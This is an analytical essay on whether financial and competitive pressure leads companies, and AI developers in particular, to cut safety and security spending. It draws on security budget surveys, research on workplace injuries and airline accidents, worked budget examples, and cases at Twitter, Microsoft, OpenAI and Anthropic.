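Security chiefs still have to fight for increases. TechTarget reported that four in five of the companies that raised their security budgets in 2023 did so in response to circumstances such as growing risk or a merger, rather than routinely. An IANS research director said in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025) that companies treat security "like any other business unit".

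### How far to trust the surveys

The consulting firm BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026 and found that security spending grew by 12% in 2025, three times the IANS figure and well above the 7% that companies had expected. For 2026, the 201 respondents to ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) reported average growth of 5%, which matches IANS.

The most optimistic figures come from a survey commissioned by Exabeam, a security software company. In *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*, Tarre (2026) reported that 95% of the survey's 750 respondents planned to raise security budgets in 2026 and 74% expected double-digit growth. Those were plans made early in the year, and Exabeam benefits if customers believe that everyone else is spending more.

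Some averages from a survey of retail and hospitality companies are inconsistent. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* covers the survey, which IANS helped run, and Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* puts the sample at more than 200 security chiefs. On average, the companies spent 3.9% of revenue on IT and 0.75% on security. That would make security about 19% of the IT budget, but the survey's figure is 5.8%. Perhaps different companies answered each question, or some pay for security outside the IT budget.

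Year-to-year changes within one survey are more reliable than the budget levels it reports, especially when many of the same people answer each year. IANS recruits the previous year's respondents first, and gives participants a copy of the results but no money. A security chief whose company collapsed or eliminated the job probably won't answer the next survey, so IANS may miss the worst cuts. The survey may also overstate cuts, because security chiefs have a reason to describe their budgets as tight, and IANS tells them they can use its report to argue for more resources.

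More importantly, none of these surveys compares a company's security budget with its accounts. They show that budgets grew more slowly as the economy weakened, but not that a shortage of money was the cause. Threats also affected budgets. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reported that the danger of AI-assisted hacking was pushing companies to spend more on security in 2026. A company with falling profits and growing threats might leave its budget unchanged, and a survey of budgets alone would not detect either pressure. Security chiefs in the retail survey did name cost control and economic pressure as the main reasons for reductions, though this is only their own account.

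### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Economists have better data on injuries at work. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied whether workplaces become more dangerous when companies can't raise enough cash for spending that would pay for itself, which economists call a financing constraint. They measured injuries because companies generally don't track what they spend on workplace safety. Much of it is staff time for training, inspections and maintenance, and safety work like this rarely has its own line in the accounts, including those of AI developers.

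Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from a US government survey for 2002 to 2009 with the parent companies' accounts. That gave them 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. The workplaces had about 4.1 injuries per 100 employees a year.

Cohn and Wardlaw first compared each workplace with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected its whole industry or state. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. At an average workplace, with 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, that is a little less than one extra injury. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this is larger than the effect earlier researchers had estimated for a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

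The order of events supports Cohn and Wardlaw's explanation. Debt in one year predicted injuries over the next two, while debt taken on after the injuries had no connection with them, so accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries when they compared different workplaces, but the link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They call this part of their evidence "far from conclusive", since a bad manager, for example, could both run up debts and neglect safety.

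They therefore looked for events that gave some companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety. One was the 2008 credit crisis. When lenders stopped lending, a company that happened to have a lot of debt due that year had to find cash to repay it, while a similar company whose debt was due later did not. Cohn and Wardlaw paired workplaces from the two kinds of company and compared how their injury rates changed between 2006–07 and 2008.

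Suppose, with invented numbers, that both workplaces in a pair start with 4 injuries per 100 workers. In 2008 the rate stays at 4 in the workplace whose parent company must repay its debt, and falls to 3.6 in the other because there is less work. The method counts the 0.4 difference as the effect of the cash shortage, even though the first workplace's rate didn't change.

Another event was a 2004 tax holiday that let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Companies brought back $312 billion. Cohn and Wardlaw also used swings in the oil price, which changed the cash available to companies that produced oil but also owned other businesses. They looked only at these companies' workplaces outside the oil business. This test is the weakest because it covers just 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies.

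The three tests broadly agree. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash flow lowers its injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%, and the effect is stronger at companies with more debt. Each event affected different companies, so a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated groups. This makes the findings much harder to attribute to a hidden cause than the result on debt alone, though they aren't proof.

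Earlier work suggested the opposite. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt committed fewer violations of US workplace safety rules, which fits an old argument that debt forces managers to be more disciplined. Cohn and Wardlaw respond that the sample was small, that the study did not compare the same workplaces over time, and that a company can save money in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. The last point also applies to AI, since a developer could keep every promise in its published safety policy while cutting safety work the policy doesn't cover.

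Cutting safety doesn't seem to benefit shareholders either. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1% lower company value, although other differences between companies could explain some of that.

### Earnings targets and lenders

A company can also be under financial pressure without running out of cash. Analysts at banks and brokers forecast listed companies' earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast even slightly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed a forecast by one cent.

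Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether managers take risks with safety to avoid missing earnings expectations. They matched earnings with US injury records for 2002 to 2011. In their own account, reposted by Metroforensics (2017), they report a sample of 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies.

About one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Caskey and Ozel estimate that the rate was 5% to 15% higher in the first group.

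Companies that missed their forecasts were presumably in worse shape than those that just met them, yet they had fewer injuries, so weak finances alone can't explain the pattern. A busy year can't explain it either, because companies that comfortably beat their forecasts were probably at least as busy. More likely, some managers who were just short of the target took extra steps to reach it. Caskey and Ozel found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the companies with more injuries. Some of the extra injuries may therefore have come from rushed work, even where the safety budget didn't change.

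Lenders can apply similar pressure. Loans usually come with conditions, called covenants, such as a ceiling on the borrower's debt. If a company breaks one, its lenders can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that worker safety deteriorates after such a breach and attributed this to cost-cutting brought on by lenders. But a company that breaks a covenant is often in trouble already, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the lenders cause.

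Outside scrutiny can help as well. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, and the effect was stronger for analysts based nearby. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts took part. This is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's result, because analysts can push a company towards a profit target and also notice when its workers get hurt. But they can only notice what the company records, so they are less useful for a danger that has not yet injured anyone.

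### Airlines and harm to customers

Airline accidents are a closer match for AI than factory injuries because they harm customers as well as a company's own workers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated each airline's accident rate from its operating profit margin in the previous year, controlling for its number of flights, their average length, its experience and changes over time that affected all airlines. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident is expensive and lowers profits in the year it happens, which could make low profits look like its cause.

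Less profitable airlines had more accidents, particularly the small and midsize ones. They also had more incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or major damage. Rose trusts the incident data less, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents, which she attributes to small samples.

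Accidents are so rare that a real decline in safety is hard to detect. In the 1980s the airlines in the study had about three accidents per million departures, so an airline with 300,000 departures a year could expect about 0.9 accidents a year. If financial trouble raised its accident rate by 10%, it would have one extra accident about every eleven years. Rose needed three decades of data from 35 airlines to find a pattern, and nobody has comparable data on the severe accidents that AI developers worry about.

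Cohn and Wardlaw list other studies in which customers or bystanders bore the risk. Companies with more debt were more likely to recall a product. Trucking companies with low stock market values had more violations at roadside inspections, and airlines in financial distress lost more baggage and were late more often. In one study of airline accidents, debt was linked to accidents only among carriers that owed more than they owned. This suggests that a moderately indebted company may be fairly safe until it gets close to failure.

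### Recessions

Recorded injuries often fall in a recession. Factories run fewer shifts and hire fewer inexperienced workers, and employees who fear for their jobs may not report minor accidents. *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) found that non-fatal accident rates across rich countries fell when unemployment rose, while fatal accidents, which are much harder to hide, showed no such pattern. Boone and van Ours concluded that workers were reporting fewer of their accidents.

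This doesn't contradict Cohn and Wardlaw. Their 2008 test compares companies within the same recession, so anything that lowered injuries everywhere doesn't affect the result. Rose's study similarly separates an airline's own profits from industry-wide changes. A recession could reduce total accidents while making the companies with the worst finances more dangerous than they would otherwise have been.

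Incident counts would be a poor way to judge an AI developer's safety in a downturn, for the same reasons. Fewer customers would mean fewer chances for its models to do damage, and employees worried about layoffs might raise fewer concerns. Incident counts could therefore fall even while the company was dismantling its safety team.

Research spending is closer to what AI safety teams do, and how it changes when business is bad depends on a company's access to credit. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion et al., 2012) followed about 13,000 French companies from 1994 to 2004 and counted a company as short of credit if it had failed to pay its suppliers. Companies with good access to credit devoted a larger share of their investment to research when business was bad, which makes sense if research disrupts production less in slow periods. Among companies short of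 credit, the share rose when business was good and fell when it was bad.

The effect appeared only in industries that depend heavily on outside finance or have few physical assets to offer as collateral. In the companies with the tightest credit, research's share of investment fell steeply in a slump and recovered less in the next upturn. If safety research follows the same pattern, a developer that cuts it in a bad year may not restore it when money returns. But the French study covered all research and development, most of which aims at products a company can sell.

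### Which evidence fits an AI developer

Studies of individual companies' finances are a better guide to AI developers in 2026 than evidence on the wider economy, because the pressure on these developers has little to do with a recession. Anthropic lost money in the third quarter while demand was growing. The company studies are also a better guide than the security surveys, which mostly describe ordinary businesses buying protection for themselves.

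With $131 billion in cash, Anthropic looks very different from a manufacturer that couldn't refinance its loans in 2008. But its computing commitments resemble debt, since most of them fall due whether or not its customers keep spending. If its revenue growth stalled and investors became reluctant to supply more money, its position would be much closer to that manufacturer's. A smaller developer that depends on raising money every year or two could reach that point sooner, and it would look a lot like the French companies that were short of credit.

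Earnings targets could affect safety spending before a developer runs short of cash. Since listing its shares in November, Anthropic has had public investors who can sell after a disappointing quarter. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that the quarters in which a developer only just meets its earnings forecast are worth watching, even if it has plenty of cash.

The injury studies don't show how much spending fell, but the earlier example of model theft gives a rough idea. In that example, the developer's best security budget was $24.7 million, which left an 8.9% chance of theft. Cutting about $4 million, or a sixth of the budget, would raise that chance by a tenth, to 9.8%. If the protection were all-or-nothing, the same cut could remove nearly all of it.

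AI developers could cut safety spending more deeply than factories do. When a worker is injured, the employer loses output and often pays compensation, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. A developer can also take chips away from safety experiments faster than a factory can change its machinery, and no outsider would see it.

AI developers may also have less to gain from cutting safety spending. By the rough estimates given earlier, OpenAI's safety team costs 1% to 4% of the company's total spending, so closing it would do little for a company that needed to save billions. Computing power for large safety experiments looks more likely to be cut than salaries. Outsiders looking for cuts would learn more from a developer's quarterly figures for safety staff and safety computing than from its accident record, which might not change for years.

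## Why would a company short of money spend too little on safety?

A bad year for a developer doesn't make its model less attractive to thieves, so the Gordon–Loeb stopping rule gives the same security budget as in a good year. Economists have several explanations for why the developer might spend less, and each calls for a different remedy. A loan would help a company that has run out of cash, but not one whose managers are trying to meet an earnings target.

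### When a dollar of safety costs more than a dollar

A company with plenty of cash can fund every project that pays for itself, so a dollar of safety spending costs it one dollar. A company short of money has to give up some of those projects. If the best project it gives up would have produced $1.50 of value per dollar, each dollar of safety spending costs it $1.50.

In the worked example, thieves have a 20% chance of copying a model, and the theft would cost the developer $500 million. After it has spent z million dollars, the next dollar of security saves 5 / (0.05z + 1)² dollars. Setting this equal to $1 gives the best budget of $24.7 million. If a dollar costs the company $1.50, the condition becomes

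5 / (0.05z + 1)² = 1.5

Then (0.05z + 1)² = 3.33, so 0.05z + 1 = 1.826 and z is $16.5 million. The developer cuts its security budget by a third, which raises the chance of theft from 8.9% to 11.0%.

A cost of $1.50 would be unusually high for protection that works straight away. In *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the returns that large companies told analysts they require from new projects. On average, these were 3 percentage points a year above the companies' cost of capital, and the gap was larger at financially constrained companies. At an extra 3% a year, $1 takes about 14 years to grow to $1.50. But for research that brings benefits after ten years, even the average gap raises the cost of a dollar to about $1.34.

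The calculation also assumes that the shortage ends before the theft happens. If the theft came during the shortage, each dollar of lost sales would also cost the company $1.50. The two effects would cancel out, and the best budget would still be $24.7 million. Economists once expected companies with little access to money to protect themselves more than others, because such companies can least afford a sudden loss.

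Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2014), in *Dynamic risk management*, found that US airlines hedged less of their fuel costs when they got into serious financial trouble. Hedging means fixing part of the price in advance, and fuel made up about 20% of operating costs at the 23 airlines they studied between 1996 and 2009. An airline typically hedged about 25% of its expected fuel costs in the year before the trouble began, less than 5% in the year it began, and almost 20% two years later. Rampini and colleagues suggest that an airline in trouble uses its scarce funds to keep flying, which leaves it exposed to the next rise in fuel prices.

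The parallel with safety is imperfect, because airlines must put up collateral for their hedges, while a company needs none to employ a security engineer. The sample also includes only ten cases of distress. But safety spending has the same basic problem, which is that the company pays now and benefits later. Wardlaw, who studied factory injuries with Cohn, told The Safety Mag that companies with cash problems often pay their debts at the expense of "softer claims that are more difficult to value".

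A company can face the same $1.50 cost when business is booming. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how safety at US metal mines changed with world metal prices in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules, which is consistent with the idea that mines give up more revenue for each hour spent on safety when ore is worth more. Injuries fell when price changes gave mines more cash without raising the revenue lost to safety work. Higher demand can therefore make mines less safe overall, even though the extra cash improves safety.

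### Failing before the harm arrives

Shareholders lose their stake when a company fails, so any later harm costs them nothing more. If a developer has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five years. A theft five years away would therefore cost its shareholders, on average, only 60% of $500 million, or $300 million.

In the worked example, the saving from the first dollar falls from $5 to $3. The best budget becomes (√3 − 1) / 0.05, or $14.6 million. If a dollar also costs the company $1.50, the condition is

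3 / (0.05z + 1)² = 1.5

so (0.05z + 1)² is 2 and the best budget is (√2 − 1) / 0.05, or $8.3 million.

| | Best budget for the company | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| No financial pressure | $24.7 million | 8.9% |
| Each dollar costs $1.50 | $16.5 million | 11.0% |
| Company bears 60% of the loss | $14.6 million | 11.5% |
| Both | $8.3 million | 14.1% |

The two pressures together cut the budget by two thirds. If each dollar spent on safety cost the company $2 and it expected to bear only 40% of the loss, the first dollar would save the company only as much as it cost, $2, so the best budget would be zero.

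If this explanation is right, developers will underspend most on preventing distant dangers. A developer with the same 10% chance of failure each year expects to bear 90% of a loss that is one year away, and its best budget for preventing that loss is still $22.4 million. It might keep its abuse filters but close the team studying the risks of models it hasn't built yet.

A reputation for quality also pays off later, so a company that may not survive has less reason to protect it. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* treats an airline's service as a choice between cash now and revenue later, which would explain why airlines in financial distress lose more baggage. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a company's promises of quality less believable. They also found that debt can make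 these promises more believable if the company's assets would sell for a lot in a liquidation. A developer that owns its chips is perhaps more likely to be in that position than one that rents them.

*Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) showed that the danger of bankruptcy can even lead a company to spend too much on preventing accidents. If an accident would bankrupt the company, part of the money it spends on prevention would otherwise have gone to its victims and creditors, so its owners pay less than the full price. Whether this outweighs the incentive to spend too little depends on how much money the company has left, so its safety budget doesn't always fall as its risk of failure rises.

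### Owners with little left to lose

Shareholders of a company that is close to failure may gain from a gamble that is bad for everyone else. Suppose a developer must repay $1 billion next year but expects to have only $900 million, so its shareholders will get nothing. If it skipped its safety tests and released a model early, it would have a 30% chance of ending up with $1.4 billion and a 70% chance of $500 million.

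On average the gamble leaves the company $130 million worse off. But the shareholders' expected payoff rises from zero to $120 million, because they keep whatever remains after the debt is paid. The creditors' expected payoff falls from $900 million to $650 million. Economists call this risk-shifting. Unlike a shortage of cash, it can lead a company to skip tests it could easily afford. A modest amount of new money wouldn't help if most of it would go to the creditors.

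*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (2016) notes that economists have written a great deal about the theory of risk-shifting but have little evidence on how common it is. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found that US banks in trouble mostly did the reverse, slowing their lending, paying smaller dividends and selling new shares. Banks have supervisors who can force them to be careful, which AI developers mostly lack. But Rampini and colleagues also found limited collateral a more plausible explanation than risk-shifting for the airlines' behaviour.

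Managers usually make these decisions, and they may care more about keeping their jobs than about taking a risky bet that could benefit shareholders. Lenders can also step in while the owners still have something to lose. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* reports that earlier research mostly studied the benefits of creditor intervention, but its own findings on injuries suggest that creditors who prevent a reckless gamble may still cause ordinary cuts to safety.

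### Earnings now, accidents later

Safety spending lowers this quarter's profit, while most of its benefit comes later or never becomes visible. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* and found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, and that companies were also willing to do so to meet a short-run target.

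Accounting adds to the pressure. Gordon and Loeb observed that security spending resembles long-term investment, but that companies book an unusually large part of it as a running cost. A company that pays $20 million for equipment with a five-year life typically records an expense of about $4 million a year. If it spends the same $20 million on security staff, the whole amount comes off this year's earnings, even though their work may also protect the company for years.

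Suppose the developer in the worked example freezes its security budget for one quarter, and the risk of theft is spread evenly over the year. Earnings for the quarter rise by $6.2 million. The chance of theft during the quarter rises from about 2.2% to 5%, which costs the developer $13.8 million on average. The freeze is a bad trade for the shareholders, but the manager has a better than 97% chance that it makes no difference anyone could notice. If this explanation is right, companies should make brief spending cuts just before earnings reports.

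Even a board with no interest in quarterly earnings would struggle to see what its money bought, because a company can only estimate how many breaches it prevented. The developer has a 63% chance of getting through five years without a theft on the full $24.7 million budget, and a 47% chance on the $8.3 million budget. Five years without a theft would therefore be very weak evidence that the smaller budget was enough.

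In the survey by Gordon and colleagues, chief financial officers were less optimistic than heads of technology or security about their companies' ability to anticipate breaches and estimate their cost. When money is tight, the executive who controls the budget may therefore be the least convinced by the case for security. An incident can make that case more persuasive. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target said it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in more secure payment cards and card readers. The plan already existed, so the breach probably changed the company's sense of urgency more than its knowledge of the technology.

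### Waiting for more information

A company may also have a good reason to postpone safety spending if it will soon know more about the risk. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn illustrated this in 2003 with a hypothetical company that could hire security consultants for a year for a non-refundable fee of $1 million. The consultants will prevent losses of either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. Both amounts are equally likely, and the company will learn after one month which is correct.

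If it hires them now, it can expect to save $120,000 a month for twelve months, or $1.44 million, which leaves $440,000 after the $1 million fee. If it waits a month and the savings are high, it can hire them for the remaining eleven months and gain $1.2 million after the fee. If the savings are low, it doesn't hire them. Waiting is therefore worth half of $1.2 million, or $600,000, on average, which is $160,000 more than hiring them now.

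Economists call the right to decide later a real option. The option is worth more when the benefit is more uncertain and when the company can't get its money back. In this example, a rich company should wait too, but a shortage of cash strengthens the case for waiting. If each dollar of the fee costs the company $1.50, hiring the consultants now loses $60,000 on average, while waiting still gains $350,000.

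Better information can remove the reason to wait. Gordon and colleagues extended the example by letting the company learn from other companies' breaches, which gives it a forecast that is right 85% of the time. The company hires the consultants immediately if the forecast is high and waits a month if it is low. This approach is worth $646,000 on average, more than always waiting. The forecast has to be right at least 72% of the time to be worth acting on.

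Harm to outsiders can also reverse the answer. Suppose outsiders lose nine times as much as the company, as in the earlier example of model theft. The consultants then prevent total losses of either $400,000 or $2 million a month, so hiring them is worth the fee in both cases. Waiting a month can't change which choice is best for society, and it allows an average of $1.2 million in losses that the consultants would have prevented.

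The argument for waiting also holds only if small losses come first and serve as a warning of large ones. The invented company loses at most $200,000 while it learns. But a developer that waits for a theft to find out whether its security is good enough can't get the model back from the thieves. Waiting makes more sense for a secure building that would take years to pay off than for safety experiments on chips that the developer could reassign next week.

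### Sensible cuts, costly cuts and mistakes

A smaller safety budget can be the right response to a smaller risk. Suppose the developer stops letting customers run its model on their own computers, which halves the thieves' chance of success to 10%. Its best security budget falls from $24.7 million to $11.6 million, and the chance of theft still falls from 8.9% to 6.3%. A developer that releases fewer products in a bad year may likewise need fewer testers. An outsider judging such a cut has to look at the remaining risk as well as the budget.

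The cut to $8.3 million is different because the danger hasn't changed. It saves $16.4 million, which is worth about $25 million to the owners when each dollar is worth $1.50. Their own expected loss rises by only $15.6 million, so the cut makes sense for them. If a theft would cost outsiders $4.5 billion, as in the earlier example, the outsiders' expected loss rises by $234 million. They bear this loss even if the developer has failed by then, as long as somebody still holds a model worth stealing.

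Some cuts, such as the one-quarter freeze, hurt the owners as well, although the freeze may suit a manager whose bonus depends on earnings. Treating a few years without an incident as proof of safety is a plain mistake, and so is cutting every department by the same percentage when some projects are all-or-nothing. In the earlier example of two computer systems that each cost $20 million to secure, a 20% cut would leave $32 million. The company could then secure only one system, and securing one without the other protects nothing.

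Companies can also keep spending too little after the shortage of money ends. Most of the companies in Gormsen and Huber's data changed their required returns less than once every five years, often to keep their investment rules stable. A developer that set a high required return while money was scarce could keep rejecting worthwhile safety projects long after it could raise money again.

The rest of a company's budget can help explain why it cut safety research. If the reason was a shortage of cash, the company should also be cutting other projects with distant benefits. If it is expanding marketing and training instead, the more likely explanation is that it values safety research less.

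### Which explanations fit which developers

Anthropic has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so a shortage of cash couldn't explain a safety cut there today. What happened at the mines in a price boom would be a better explanation, as would earnings pressure now that its shares are listed. The chance of failing first looks too remote to matter much unless its growth stops.

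OpenAI has more reason to worry about cash. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the second, even though revenue grew by about half. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites a higher estimate of $13.5 billion for the quarterly loss. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports that the company has $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030 and has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion. That would cover about half of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027.

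At $45 billion a year, OpenAI uses about $123 million of cash a day. If its safety team costs $400 million a year, as guessed earlier, closing it would save about three days' worth of cash. Adding $1 billion for the team's computing power would raise the saving to about eleven days. The chance that the company fails before its safety research brings any benefit could matter more than these savings, especially for research that won't be useful until the 2030s.

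Risk-shifting doesn't seem to describe OpenAI so far, because it applies when a company's shares are close to worthless, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. The planned sale gives OpenAI a reason to cut safety spending, since it wants to show smaller losses, but also a reason to maintain it, since a serious accident just before the sale would hurt the company badly.

Google DeepMind's parent company is profitable and very unlikely to fail before a harm occurs. It also has other businesses that an AI accident could damage. On those grounds, a division should spend more on safety than an independent developer of the same size, because its parent has more to lose.

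But a division can be short of money inside a rich company, because head office sets its budget. Its managers may also have quarterly targets to meet. Head office can make an exception for safety. Gormsen and Huber found that since 2016 some of the largest energy companies have required lower returns from their greener divisions than from the rest of the business. A technology company could do the same for safety research, so that its AI division could fund long-term projects that would fall short of the company's usual required return.

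## What have AI developers done under financial and competitive pressure?

AI developers have closed safety teams and loosened safety promises since 2022, but they have also held back models they could have sold. Outsiders rarely know whether total safety spending fell in these cases. The best-documented cut happened at Twitter, which was not a leading AI developer. Most later cases happened while developers were growing fast and competing for customers and chips.

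### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies hired heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic and laid off tens of thousands of people when growth slowed in 2022. Several cut teams that worked on AI ethics or on trust and safety (policing abuse such as harassment and fraud).

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 in a deal that left it with about $13 billion of debt. Within days the company laid off about half its employees, including nearly everyone who studied bias in its algorithms. Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, said his department had lost only about 15% of its staff.

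The cuts continued, and by May 2023 trust and safety staff had fallen by 30% worldwide, according to a January 2024 report by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can demand answers from online platforms. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, from 279 to 55. Musk said the whole workforce had been cut by roughly 80%. If the counts are comparable, trust and safety's share of the company's staff rose, much as security's share of IT spending rose when IT budgets were tight. But the company had lost most of the engineers who build the tools for detecting abuse.

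Microsoft was highly profitable when it closed its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had left it with seven. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton obtained a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, in which an executive described intense pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft said it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years.

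Anthropic, by contrast, delayed a release at some commercial cost. According to its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known, while Anthropic waited until March 2023 to release Claude. Anthropic was then a small company with few chips for serving customers, so nobody can say how much of that success it gave up by waiting.

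### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got close to that amount, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team received computing power through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which was reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews.

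OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other teams. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They also emphasized testing models in development over theories about controlling later ones, a shift one would expect from a company that gives little weight to distant dangers.

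In a letter, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would still devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). It also said the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company, not one team. On that reading, OpenAI could refuse Superalignment's requests and still keep the pledge, provided that other teams used the chips for safety.

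The promise was vague about timing as well. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or very little until the final year. The choice matters, but so does the company's growth, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had in 2023. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what OpenAI had "secured", the pledge required these shares of its total capacity:

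| Meaning of the pledge | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The 2023 amount could be larger if OpenAI had already contracted for chips it had not yet received. Even so, growth made the pledge much easier to keep. The team was asking for chips when keeping the pledge would have been expensive. OpenAI could probably have kept it later without making safety a priority.

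Kahn's account is good evidence that OpenAI gave one team, Superalignment, less than the public had reason to expect. It doesn't show that safety spending fell, since the team was new and its budget started at zero. None of the sources described OpenAI as short of money. Five said access to chips got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, and another said the problem had existed from the beginning.

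### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That August, US senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the launch, citing a Washington Post report that the safety team had sped through tests for catastrophic harm to meet a launch date the company had set itself. According to the Post, the team had about a week. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

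OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer and better behaved before releasing it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testing time at the company had since fallen from months to days. OpenAI attributed the change partly to automation and described its safety practices as rigorous. That same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

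Shorter tests can cost as much as longer ones if more people and chips work on them at once. GPT-4o also resembled a model that OpenAI had already tested at length. But some problems take time to find, however many people are looking. A person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If OpenAI gave up fewer sales for testing than before, its safety spending, including that lost revenue, fell even if it paid its testers just as much.

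### Anthropic's looser promise and restricted model

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped that commitment in its original form. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to regular public reports on the risks of its models.

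Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that promises to stop alone made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His argument was about competition rather than money, and Anthropic had just raised $30 billion. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives the argument some support, because in it a company level with its rival gains no safety by pausing alone. The argument is weaker for a company in the lead, which can slow down for a while without being overtaken.

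When Anthropic changed the policy, it didn't cut any budget, but it reduced the amount it had promised to sacrifice in the worst case, which could have been many times its annual safety budget. In the same month, it refused the US government's terms for using its models and lost federal business as a result, so it was still giving up some revenue for its principles.

Two months later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, and decided not to sell it to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

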